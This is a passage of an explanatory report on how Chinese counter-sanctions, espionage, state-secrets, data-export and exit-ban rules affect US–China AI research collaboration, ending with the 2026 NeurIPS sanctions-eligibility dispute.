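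The ministry's blocking rules of January 2021 instead target people who obey foreign sanctions. They let the ministry forbid compliance with a particular foreign measure, but only if the measure stops Chinese parties from doing normal business with a third country, as Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026) explains. The rules therefore cover American sanctions on a Chinese company for buying Iranian oil, but not a ban on Americans working with a Chinese laboratory, because such a ban involves no third country.

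The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 covers "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organizations in any field. The official text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法* (2021), lets the government list anyone who directly or indirectly helps to make, decide on or carry out such a measure. The government can also act against a listed person's spouse and immediate family, and against the senior managers of a listed organization. If Beijing listed an American university, it could also freeze the university president's property in China.

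In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 803 (*实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定*), which implements the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and widens it. The government can now list foreign organizations and individuals who carry out, assist or support acts that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests, even if no foreign sanction is involved. It can freeze their property, including bank deposits, unpaid debts and intellectual property, so a listed university could lose the use of its Chinese patents.

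Decree 834, dated March 31, 2026, protects supply chains. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) says that foreign entities that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies can face trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions. Morrison Foerster adds that the decree covers people who illegally collect information about supply chains inside China. A scholar who interviews Chinese engineers about where their chips come from has more reason to worry about the rule on collecting information than a machine-learning theorist.

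The State Council's Decree 835 followed a week later. It is dated April 7, but the state news agency published the text on April 13, and law firms disagree about which day it took effect.

### How Decree 835 works

The Ministry of Justice, together with other agencies, decides whether a foreign measure is improper. Anyone may ask the ministry to examine a measure, including a Chinese university that has lost its American partner. Under Xinhua's text of the *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), the ministry must consider whether the measure breaks international law, whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection with the conduct it regulates, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens and organizations. It may also consider "other factors".

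An American university's best argument would be on the question of connection. The United States has a clear connection with what a university in Boston does with its own money, but a much weaker one with what a Chinese-run laboratory does in Shanghai. The ministry weighs all the factors together, though, and could still decide against the university.

If the ministry finds a measure improper, it may announce this publicly. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* says that after such an announcement, nobody may carry out the measure or help others do so. The decree's own text is arguably stricter, because it states the ban as a general rule and makes the announcement optional. A Chinese court could read the ban as covering measures about which the ministry has made no announcement.

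The ministry can also issue a prohibition order, which forbids a specific organization or person from carrying out the measure. Officials may inspect premises, copy documents, question the people involved and order them to change their conduct.

The Chinese government can put foreigners on a "malicious entity list" if they promote an improper measure or take part in carrying it out. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* translates all 20 articles of the decree. The government can deport listed people, freeze their assets in China, fine them, and forbid anyone in China to cooperate with them or give them data. It can do the same to any organization that a listed party controls or helped to set up or run. Beijing could therefore penalize a joint campus in China if it listed the campus's American parent.

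Chinese citizens and organizations can sue anyone who harms their rights by carrying out an improper measure. They can ask a Chinese court for damages and an order to stop.

The decree has two kinds of exemption. A Chinese citizen or organization that needs to comply with a foreign measure can apply to the Ministry of Justice for permission. Foreign organizations cannot apply, although their Chinese-incorporated subsidiaries presumably can. Anyone who needs to deal with a listed party can ask the relevant department for permission. A listed party can also ask to be removed from the list, for instance by showing that it has corrected its conduct.

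The heaviest penalties apply to people who defy a prohibition order or evade countermeasures. They can lose access to government contracts, foreign trade and cross-border data transfers, and the government can fine them or stop them from leaving China. The decree sets no maximum fine. It also creates no new crimes, according to Reed Smith, but existing criminal law could apply.

By late August 2026, according to CMS, the ministry had publicly declared two foreign measures improper but had issued no prohibition orders and listed no malicious entities. Both measures concerned European Union subsidy investigations, one involving the scanner company Nuctech and the other the online retailer JD.com. Beijing objected to European demands for information held in China. It has not yet used the decree against American sanctions.

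### The first order against US sanctions

Beijing used its older blocking rules against US sanctions on oil refiners. On April 24, 2026, OFAC put Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian on the SDN List, accusing it of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. Hengli denied ever trading with Iran. On May 2 the Commerce Ministry issued its first blocking order, which covered the US sanctions on Hengli and four smaller refiners. It declared that the listings, asset freezes and transaction bans "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed".

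The order binds all Chinese people and organizations, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreign nationals in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). A bank in Shanghai could therefore break Chinese law by freezing Hengli's account to satisfy OFAC. The ministry can warn the bank, order it to correct its conduct or fine it, and Hengli could sue the bank to recover its losses. A bank can apply for an exemption, and the ministry should normally decide within 30 days.

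The order forbade companies to obey the US sanctions, but it did not protect banks from US penalties, and Chinese officials seemed to know this. Within days, China's financial regulator advised the largest banks to pause new loans to the five refiners, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). It probably did so because the United States could do more harm to a large Chinese bank than China could compensate for.

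Washington at first kept adding sanctions. On May 11 it sanctioned 12 more people and companies over Iranian oil sales to China and repeated its threat to act against foreign companies that supported the trade, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions More Entities, Individuals Over Iran Oil Sales* (2026). After visiting China that month, President Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refiners. In June the Treasury licensed sales of Iranian oil for 60 days, but Xinhua's *U.S. issues temporary license for Iranian oil sales* (2026) links this to a ceasefire arrangement with Iran, so the blocking order probably had little to do with it. In September Beijing was still asking Washington to lift its Iran-related sanctions on Chinese companies, according to 许's *China urges US to lift sanctions on Chinese firms, citizens* (2026).

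### Whether the rules cover research

Countermeasures under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and Decree 835 can ban "cooperation" as well as transactions. CISTEC's *中国反外国制裁法の実施規定の公布について* (2025), an analysis by a Japanese trade-control body, concludes that Beijing can now impose these countermeasures in any field. Neither the law nor the decree has a counterpart to the American information exemption or the fundamental research exclusion.

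Beijing also treats American restrictions on research as sanctions. In July 2026 the Pentagon updated its section 1286 list of foreign institutions that it accuses of problematic activities. China's Commerce Ministry, MOFCOM, accused Washington of erecting "discriminatory barriers" and weaponizing scientific cooperation, and called the list a "Sanctions List" in the heading of its response. If an American university ended a project because its partner was on the list, Beijing would probably consider the university to be carrying out a discriminatory measure.

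A lawsuit would be harder to win than that suggests, because the Chinese side must show that the university or journal harmed its legal rights. If OFAC blocked a Chinese institute, the risks would probably look like this:

| Act | Risk of a successful suit in China | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| University ends a joint laboratory halfway through the agreement | High | It breaks a contract, and the partner can point to lost money |
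| University lets the agreement expire | Low | The partner had no right to a renewal |
| Journal rejects a new paper because of the author's employer | Fairly low | Authors have no right to publication, and the loss is hard to measure |
| Journal withdraws an accepted paper for the same reason | Moderate | The author may have a contract and may have paid a fee |
| Professor in Boston stops answering emails | Very low | She probably owed the institute nothing |

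US law usually does not require a journal to reject a paper because its author works for a company on the Entity List. A journal that does so could argue that it made its own editorial decision and was not carrying out a US measure. A Chinese judge would be unlikely to accept this argument if the rejection letter mentioned US sanctions.

A contract may not protect the university either. A Singaporean shipping company refused to deliver goods worth about 5 million yuan because of foreign sanctions on the Chinese sender. Although the contract was under Singaporean law, the Shanghai Maritime Court applied the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and ordered the company to pay damages, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). China's highest court published the ruling as a model in June 2026. By the same reasoning, a clause choosing New York law for a joint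 laboratory would not stop a Chinese court from applying Chinese law, and a clause letting the university leave if sanctions arose might not help much.

To collect the money, a Chinese court can seize what the university owns in China, but an American court would almost certainly refuse to enforce a judgment that punished someone for obeying American law. A university with no property, staff or students in China could therefore mostly ignore the suit. A listing by the Chinese government would be harder to ignore, since it could stop every Chinese researcher from working with the university.

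### Scholars and institutes that Beijing has punished

China has sanctioned scholars and research bodies, though apparently never for ending a collaboration. In March 2021, before the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law existed, it sanctioned the German think tank MERICS and several academics in a dispute over Xinjiang. The academics included Adrian Zenz, who studies the region, and Joanne Smith Finley of Newcastle University. In April 2023 China used that law against the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that had hosted Taiwan's president, and barred Chinese universities from cooperating with the institute.

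Beijing has recently also targeted organizations that mainly do research. In October 2025 it put TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they work, on the Unreliable Entity List with several other companies. Its reasons for listing the group included "egregious remarks related to China" and help for foreign governments, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). On August 5, 2026, it listed six American entities for assisting US sanctions over Xinjiang. They include Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, and Verite, which investigates working conditions (Xinhua, *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities*, 2026). Nobody in China may now engage in "transactions, cooperation or other related activities" with them.

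These cases suggest that Beijing cares more about people who supply evidence or arguments for sanctions than about people who obey them. An American academic who helped the Commerce Department trace a Chinese laboratory's links to the army would run a much greater risk than a dean who closed a joint project on a lawyer's advice. Since September 15, 2026, another decree has explicitly allowed immigration officials to refuse entry to foreigners on any of the lists.

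No American university seems to be on any of the lists, perhaps partly because listing one would also hurt the Chinese scientists who work with it. Beijing has other ways to respond to academic exclusion, as the boycott of the AI conference NeurIPS showed.

### A university with a campus in China

New York University and Duke University each run a campus in China with Chinese partner universities. Each campus is a separate legal entity under Chinese law. An American university with this arrangement would be in serious difficulty if the United States sanctioned one of the campus's partners.

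Suppose an American university's Shanghai campus runs an AI laboratory with a Chinese company, and OFAC blocks the company. The university must stop giving the laboratory money or services, and every American professor at the campus must stop working for the laboratory. The campus is not a US person, so under most sanctions programmes it could keep running the laboratory without them. But it might depend on American funding, American software and American managers who approve its spending.

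If the campus pulls out, the company can sue it in Shanghai, and the campus may also have to pay a fine if Beijing has issued an order against the sanctions. An American professor there is in the worst position, because he commits a crime under US law if he knowingly keeps helping the laboratory and may violate the Chinese order if he stops because of the sanctions. The May 2026 order covered foreign nationals in China, and a later one could too.

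A Chinese partner could also sue the campus over decisions made in New York. In 2023 Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company not itself under US sanctions, tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two American banks. The transfers never went through, and after OFAC sanctioned the trader in 2024, the banks said they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC. In early 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries for the full sum, according to Morrison Foerster. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases, which were pending when the firm wrote. If Haiyue wins, a Chinese university could use the same approach against a campus whose American parent had withheld research money.

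Permission from either government would resolve the conflict. Squire Patton Boggs (2026) suggests that companies caught between OFAC and the May blocking order apply to the Commerce Ministry for an exemption or to OFAC for a licence. A campus could do the same, but CMS knows of no public example of an exemption under Decree 835. By applying for one, the campus would also reveal to Beijing which American sanctions it wanted to obey.

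The campus could try to avoid the conflict by having its American staff step aside while their Chinese colleagues kept the laboratory open. This would satisfy OFAC if the Americans really had no further role. It would also give the company less reason to sue, since the laboratory would still exist.

An American university with a joint campus in China would probably follow US law if it had to choose between the two countries' rules. Most of its money and staff are in the United States, where a wilful violation can lead to prison. But it could lose the campus as a result. If China then listed the university, the Chinese side of the campus would need official permission to keep working with it.

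### Beijing's case and the objections to it

Beijing mainly argues that sanctions are legitimate only if the United Nations Security Council authorizes them or they have some other basis in international law. The Commerce Ministry said in May that US sanctions on the refiners interfered with normal trade between China and other countries. The argument is strongest where Washington punishes foreigners for trade that is legal in their own countries. Many governments dislike such "secondary" sanctions, and since 1996 the European Union has had a law against complying with some of them.

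Beijing's objection to US sanctions is much weaker when applied to ordinary sanctions, which restrict only what Americans may do. Every country limits its own citizens' dealings with foreigners, and China does so each time it bans cooperation with a listed American group. In Decree 835, China also claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate" connection with China, which is close to the power it objects to Washington using.

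Foreign lawyers complain mostly about uncertainty. CMS calls the test for an improper measure "deliberately broad" and says it is hard to predict which foreign requests will count as improper. The European law, by contrast, lists the American statutes it covers. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) notes that Decree 835 took effect with no grace period. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* warns that a foreign company may no longer be able to cite its duties under foreign law to justify ending a relationship with a Chinese partner.

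Some Chinese lawyers see Decree 835 differently. The title of one commentary, CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), presents it as moderate. Beijing's record so far gives that view some support, since it has issued one blocking order in five years and has not used the decree's harshest parts.

China might abandon that restraint in a war over Taiwan. If the United States blocked China's main AI laboratories, the Ministry of Justice could declare the whole sanctions programme improper in a single announcement. The ministry made its first announcement under Decree 835 about a month after the decree appeared, so an American campus in China might have only days or weeks to decide which government to obey.

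## China's secrecy, espionage and exit rules

Chinese secrecy and espionage rules can make an ordinary conversation about unpublished research an offence, even in peacetime. Suppose an American professor asks a friend at a Chinese AI company whether its unreleased model deceived the people testing it. American law generally lets her ask, but his answer might count as espionage under Chinese law, even if she has no ties to an intelligence agency. Neither of them could be sure beforehand whether it would.

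### What counts as espionage

China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023. The 2014 version covered passing "state secrets or intelligence" to foreigners. The revision added other documents, data, materials and items related to national security interests but did not define them, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023).

Article 4 of the law, in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), prohibits stealing, "spying out", illegally buying or illegally providing such material. The clause covers foreign institutions, organizations and individuals of any kind, including universities, and not only spies. The friend could be liable for providing the test results, and the professor for seeking them if she later travelled to China.

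The word "illegally" gives the friend some protection, because he could argue that no rule stopped him from describing the test. But article 4 does not say which rules make a disclosure illegal. NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that almost any document or data could be treated as relevant to China's security, and that this creates legal risks for academics and researchers. The centre's job is to make Americans wary of China, but the law's wording supports its warning.

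Serious espionage is a crime. For lesser cases, the law provides for a warning, a fine or up to 15 days' detention, according to China Daily's translation. The fine is at most 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), unless the person made more than that from the offence. The state security organs handle both kinds of case, according to Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*. During an investigation they can also examine data and electronic devices and stop people from crossing the border, Lokmat Times reports. A researcher could therefore have a laptop searched and miss conferences abroad without ever going on trial.

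### State secrets and "work secrets"

The State Secrets Law has clearer limits. LexisNexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters that vitally affect national security and interests, that officials have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a limited time. The category includes scientific and technological matters as well as military and diplomatic ones. The revision in force since May 1, 2024, kept this broad definition, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024).

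The revision also added "work secrets" in article 64. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the law does not clearly define them. Al Jazeera's *China broadens law on state secrets to include ‘work secrets’* quotes the state news agency's description of them as information that is not a state secret but "will cause certain adverse effects if leaked". Government agencies and "work units" must protect work secrets, and a public university can be a work unit. Its unpublished advice to a ministry on regulating AI could easily qualify as one.

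Officials could decide that a leaked work secret had a bearing on national security, because the Counter-Espionage Law no longer requires the information to be a state secret. CBL Translations' *China Law Library* argues that work secrets differ fundamentally from state secrets, because leaking them does much less harm and the law protects them less strictly. This is a fair reading of the State Secrets Law by itself.

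### A question about unpublished model tests

The law gives no list that the professor's friend could check before answering her. The risks would probably look something like this:

| What she asks | Risk to him | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How a published test works | Very low | The answer is already public |
| Why his university's draft paper left out an experiment | Fairly low | Unpublished, but ordinary academic talk |
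| Whether his company's unreleased model deceived its testers | Moderate | Confidential, and officials might see a national interest in it |
| What a ministry found when it tested the model | High | Probably a work secret, and possibly a state secret |
| Whether the model can break into power-grid software | High | Plainly bears on national security |
| Which army units use the model | Very high | Probably a state secret |

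Foreign safety researchers most want to see results about dangerous AI abilities, which are also the easiest results to connect to national security. A Chinese researcher who warned an American colleague about a hazard he had found would therefore take a larger risk than one who shared a benchmark score.

Even if the results had nothing to do with security, they might be a trade secret. Since 2021, article 219-1 of the Criminal Law has made it a crime to supply trade secrets illegally to foreign organizations or individuals. The maximum prison sentence is five years in ordinary cases and longer in serious ones, and the article does not require the company to show a loss. The company's approval of the disclosure would mostly remove this problem, but it would not settle the question of national security.

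### Articles 111 and 112 of the Criminal Law

Article 111 of China's Criminal Law is the main legal risk for someone who supplies information to foreigners. It punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides state secrets or "intelligence" for a foreign organization or individual. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison. It can be lighter in minor cases and rise to life in very serious ones, and article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm to the state is especially grave.

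The Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" in 2001 as matters that bear on national security and interests and are not yet public, or should not become public under the relevant rules. Unpublished research can meet that definition. The court also said that article 111 applies to material not marked secret if the person knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security. The friend therefore could not rely on the lack of a marking, but he could argue that a test for deception has no bearing on national security. For most academic work, that argument ought to succeed.

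Article 112, on aiding the enemy in wartime, has limited relevance to research collaboration, even in a war over Taiwan. It punishes people who supply an enemy with weapons, military equipment or military materials, usually with ten years to life in prison, though Article 113 also allows the death penalty. It does not list research papers, advice or emails. Article 3 of the same law allows convictions only for acts that the law expressly makes criminal, which counts against stretching "military materials" to include a proof about neural networks.

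The closest cases would involve things an army could use directly. A rack of servers sent to an American military laboratory could be military material. The weights of a model that picks out ships in satellite images might be military equipment, at least if the sender built the model for that purpose. The weights of a general chatbot are harder to classify, though "equipment" fits them poorly.

Prosecutors would rarely need to stretch article 112 to cover information, because article 111 already does and has the same maximum penalty. Article 110, on espionage, covers people who accept tasks from foreign spy agencies or point out targets for an enemy to bombard.

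Article 112 could apply without a declaration of war, at least on one reading. Article 451 of the Criminal Law defines wartime to include when troops receive a combat mission or come under surprise attack. That definition formally covers only the chapter on crimes by soldiers, but a court could easily apply it to article 112 as well. An undeclared war might therefore count as wartime under Chinese criminal law but not under the US Trading with the Enemy Act. Unlike the US, China appears to have no general ban on writing to an enemy. Even in a declared war, a letter of condolence from Beijing to Boston would be legal in China unless another rule prohibited it.

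Chinese criminal law also applies to Chinese citizens abroad. A Chinese doctoral student in Michigan who told her supervisor about secret work at her old laboratory in Beijing could be prosecuted when she returned to China.

### Technology and data that need permission

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use goods, technology and services, and related technical data. Like the American deemed-export rule, it can apply when nothing crosses a border, because it controls what Chinese citizens and organizations provide to foreigners. It is broader than the American rule in that it depends on who provides the technology as well as where the technology is. The student in Michigan might therefore need a Chinese licence to show her American supervisor a controlled design she had brought from Beijing.

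A separate catalogue lists technologies whose export China bans or restricts on broader economic grounds. In August 2020 the commerce and science ministries added several AI entries, including speech recognition and "interactive understanding" for AI interfaces, automatic exam marking, and content recommendation based on analysis of users' data. Many people connected the last entry with TikTok, whose sale Washington was then demanding. These entries predate modern chatbots, but "interactive understanding" could plausibly cover the unpublished methods behind them.

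An exporter of a restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before holding substantive negotiations, and then a licence for the contract. The rules cover transfers through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. That description fits a joint laboratory with a contract fairly well, but it hardly fits two professors writing a theory paper together. The catalogue's AI entries have no clear counterpart to the American fundamental research exclusion. The commerce ministry included a similar exemption when it restricted rare-earth technology in October 2025, covering technology that was already public or belonged to basic scientific research, but it suspended the whole measure a month later.

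Research data have a more generous exemption. Under rules the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, data from academic cooperation may go abroad without a security assessment if they contain no personal information or "important data". The Data Security Law of 2021 applies that term to data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. Under the 2024 rules, an organization need not treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have publicly declared the data important. This standard is much clearer than the espionage law, and it would let most AI teams share test logs and synthetic datasets.

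Medical data are harder to share. A hospital in Nanjing would need a security assessment to send identifiable chest X-rays of 12,000 patients to Michigan, because health records count as sensitive and the limit for sensitive data is 10,000 people a year. If the hospital truly anonymized the scans, they would no longer be personal information under Chinese law. The Justice Department's rule on Americans' health records has no such exception, so a project that exchanged anonymized scans could be legal for the Chinese side but illegal for the American side.

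The Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval. If OFAC demanded the records of a joint project, the American university could hand over its own copies, but its Chinese partner could not legally send records stored in China without that approval. Illegally exporting important data can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

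### Travel approval and exit bans

Many Chinese academics need permission to travel for work. Public universities approve their staff's official trips, and the State Secrets Law requires people with access to secrets to get approval before leaving the country. Since 2025, journalists have reported that similar controls now cover private AI companies, but none of these reports is based on a published rule.

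*China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) summarizes the first, which appeared in the Wall Street Journal in February 2025. Chinese officials told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. Those who still went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell officials whom they had met, so officials might also hear about their conversations with Americans. According to the report, the officials feared leaks, and arrests like that of the Huawei executive whom Canada detained at Washington's request.

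By May 2026, advice on foreign travel had become a requirement for some people. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval for any foreign trip. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer. Previously, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. The sources could not say how many people the rule covered.

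In September, China extended the controls to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now needed approval even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). It was not a total ban, and it was unclear whether it covered every restricted employee's family. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. The three reports are consistent with each other and probably right in outline, but they contain little information about how the controls affect an ordinary doctoral student at Tsinghua.

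Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company, according to Fortune (2026). Chinese officials said they would review the deal because Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, summoned the founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing, questioned them about foreign-investment rules, and then told them they could not leave China. This account comes from three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Meta said the $2 billion deal "complied fully with applicable law", The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

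The block on the sale itself is official. On April 27 the commission prohibited the foreign purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw, in a one-line statement that gave no reasons, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The case concerned the sale of a company, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat joint papers. But it suggests that Beijing can still act against Chinese AI experts who have moved abroad if they return for a meeting.

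### The exit rules of September 2026

A State Council regulation on entering and leaving China, Order 841, took effect on September 15, 2026. The clause that matters most to engineers, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry and other departments to bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The regulation limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years, but it sets no time limit for this one.

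Officials must normally give the person written reasons for an exit ban and explain how to challenge it. They may withhold this information if disclosing it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer might learn about a ban only at the airport.

Under another clause, a citizen who commits illegal acts overseas that endanger national security and interests can be banned from leaving China for up to three years after returning. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) points out that an embassy and a provincial government can make this judgment together without involving a court. This makes a visit home riskier than it used to be for a Chinese student in California.

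Beijing says foreigners have misread the regulation. The National Immigration Administration told the state-run Global Times, in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), that the regulation would not affect normal travel, study or business. An unnamed professor at China's police university added that the technology clause requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, so it does not target academic exchange. He also noted that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad would seriously damage national security. 宋 and 管 (2026), in the law firm commentary *841 号令深度解读*, agree that the regulation creates no general duty to get approval before leaving, but they expect it to overlap with the rules on exporting technology and data.

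CISTEC, the Japanese trade-control body, reads the regulation more broadly. It thinks article 4 gives a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one on the Manus founders, even where nobody has broken an export rule. The Chinese professor's reading fits the text of the technology clause better. But article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law already lets the Ministry of State Security stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security once abroad, without requiring a violation. The professor's two conditions therefore protect researchers less than he suggests.

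The regulation also makes anyone who writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy, and lets officials ask travellers for documents and electronic data to check why they are travelling. If an American conference invited a Chinese speaker for "cultural exchange" and then held a technical workshop, the speaker could get into serious trouble.

### Warnings and prosecutions

The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, opened a public account on the messaging app WeChat in August 2023. It has used the account to warn scholars and students that foreign spies may pose as academics, consultants or recruiters. In a typical story, the spy first pays for a harmless report based on public sources and later asks for internal material. A genuine offer from an American institute to pay a Chinese researcher for writing about AI policy would look much the same at first.

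Chinese courts have punished scientists severely, mostly for dealings that prosecutors described as spying. In 2008 China executed Wo Weihan, a medical researcher, for spying for Taiwan. In March 2025 the ministry announced a death sentence for a former engineer at a research institute, whom it named only as Liu and accused of selling secrets to a foreign intelligence agency. Outsiders can do little to check such cases because the courts try them in secret.

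The case of Xue Feng is closer to ordinary research. Xue, an American geologist born in China, helped his employer, an American information company, buy a database on Chinese oil wells. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison on state secrets charges. His supporters said the database had been for sale and that officials classified it only after the purchase. If they were right, checking beforehand whether it was classified would not have protected him.

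There seems to be no public case of China prosecuting an AI researcher merely for writing papers or discussing science with foreigners. The thousands of joint papers published since China revised its espionage law in 2023 support Beijing's claim that it tolerates normal exchange. But court records don't include researchers who decide not to answer a question, so prosecutions may be few partly because the warnings work.

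### What mobilization would add

The National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010 would give Beijing faster ways to cut contact. It applies when something threatens China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security, so a crisis over Taiwan would qualify even without a declaration of war. The Standing Committee of the national legislature decides on mobilization and the president announces it.

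The government could then control telecommunications and information networks, restrict where people go, and requisition civilian property. It could shut off a university's foreign email or take over the computers a joint project was using to train its model. The law also makes most men aged 18 to 60 and most women aged 18 to 55 liable for defence duties. If officials assigned a laboratory's staff to military work, much of what those researchers knew would become secret, and previously safe conversations could fall under article 111.

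## Why institutions restrict more contact than the law requires

Universities, journals and conferences often refuse contact with Chinese researchers even when the law allows it. An institution can face a fine for accepting a paper from a blocked company, but usually faces no consequences for rejecting a paper it could legally have accepted. In March 2026 the world's largest machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, told researchers at Huawei and other Chinese companies that it could not accept their papers, although no American law required it to refuse them.

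### Why refusing is the easy choice

OFAC's likely fine for a small, innocent mistake is far lower than the alarming maximum that a lawyer's memo might cite. Under OFAC's enforcement guidelines, the base penalty for an ordinary violation worth less than $1,000 is $1,000, even if the organization never reported it. Because peer review is unpaid, one peer review that broke the rules by mistake would probably fall into that band. But a conference that handles 20,000 papers could make the same mistake hundreds of times, and the legal fees for answering OFAC's questions could exceed the fine.

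Institutions are also cautious because the word "services" is vague. The law professors who challenged the sanctions on the International Criminal Court had stopped writing blog posts because they could not tell what the word covered. A conference faces the same uncertainty when dealing with thousands of authors it has never met.

Software makes it easy to check names but not to interpret a match. OFAC's search tool is free and takes seconds to use, and commercial products search dozens of lists from several governments at once. Matches to Chinese names are especially hard to interpret because thousands of people can share one spelling in the Latin alphabet. Institutions have a reason to reject an author even when the match is false, because rejection takes a minute and clearing the match properly takes an hour.

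American law does little to discourage institutions from restricting more than it requires. OFAC does not fine anyone for excessive caution, and a rejected author rarely has grounds to sue. Discrimination law would bar a university from refusing to work with everyone of Chinese origin, but it does not prohibit excluding people because of the company they work for. China's rules against complying with foreign sanctions penalize some refusals, but a lawsuit there poses little threat to an institution without assets in China.

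### The NeurIPS dispute

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) belongs to a non-profit foundation in San Diego. The foundation is therefore a US person, even when it holds the conference abroad, as it did in Sydney in 2026. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main programme in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). China passed the United States that year in the number of papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis that The Wire China cites.

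On March 23, the foundation published its 2026 handbook. The handbook said that American law prohibited providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so NeurIPS could not accept their papers. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions.

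The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* confirms that the NeurIPS handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool. That tool returns companies under every kind of OFAC sanction, including companies whose securities Americans may not buy. Reuters named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies affected, and The Wire China added the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. NeurIPS had in effect treated a ban on buying Huawei's bonds as a ban on reviewing its engineers' papers. Most of the leading Chinese universities under American restrictions were unaffected, because they are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which OFAC's tool does not search.

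News reports disagreed about which list NeurIPS meant. An automated summary on Caixin's site described Huawei, SenseTime and SMIC as being on the SDN List, which would have made the ban largely correct. The organizers' account is more reliable. NeurIPS (2026) admitted that the tool covered a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than the foundation had to follow.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on March 25 by calling on all Chinese computer scientists to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, according to the state newspaper Guangming Daily. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its directory of recommended conferences unless the organizers promptly corrected the rule. Chinese universities use the directory when deciding promotions, so removal could have made a NeurIPS paper much less useful to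 a young researcher. The Chinese Association of Automation joined the call, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

Some researchers outside China protested too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, said on March 26 that she would not review for the conference that year, although the rule did not affect her.

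On March 27, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an official body that brings together the country's scientific societies, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It also said it would not count papers from the conference when researchers applied to its programmes, though it would still recognize a paper's academic influence if a Chinese scholarly society had evaluated it. Some accounts attribute the refusal to count papers to the CCF, which had only threatened to delist the conference.

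NeurIPS apologized the same day, four days after publishing the handbook. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, changed the link, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal duties.

### The corrected rule

The new text, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars parties on the SDN List and anyone the foundation "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It says NeurIPS will consider papers from parties the government labels "Non-SDN", so Huawei's engineers could submit again.

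This is much closer to the law, but it wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury. An April 2026 version of the handbook repeats the error and reduces the eligibility section to a link labelled as State Department guidelines.

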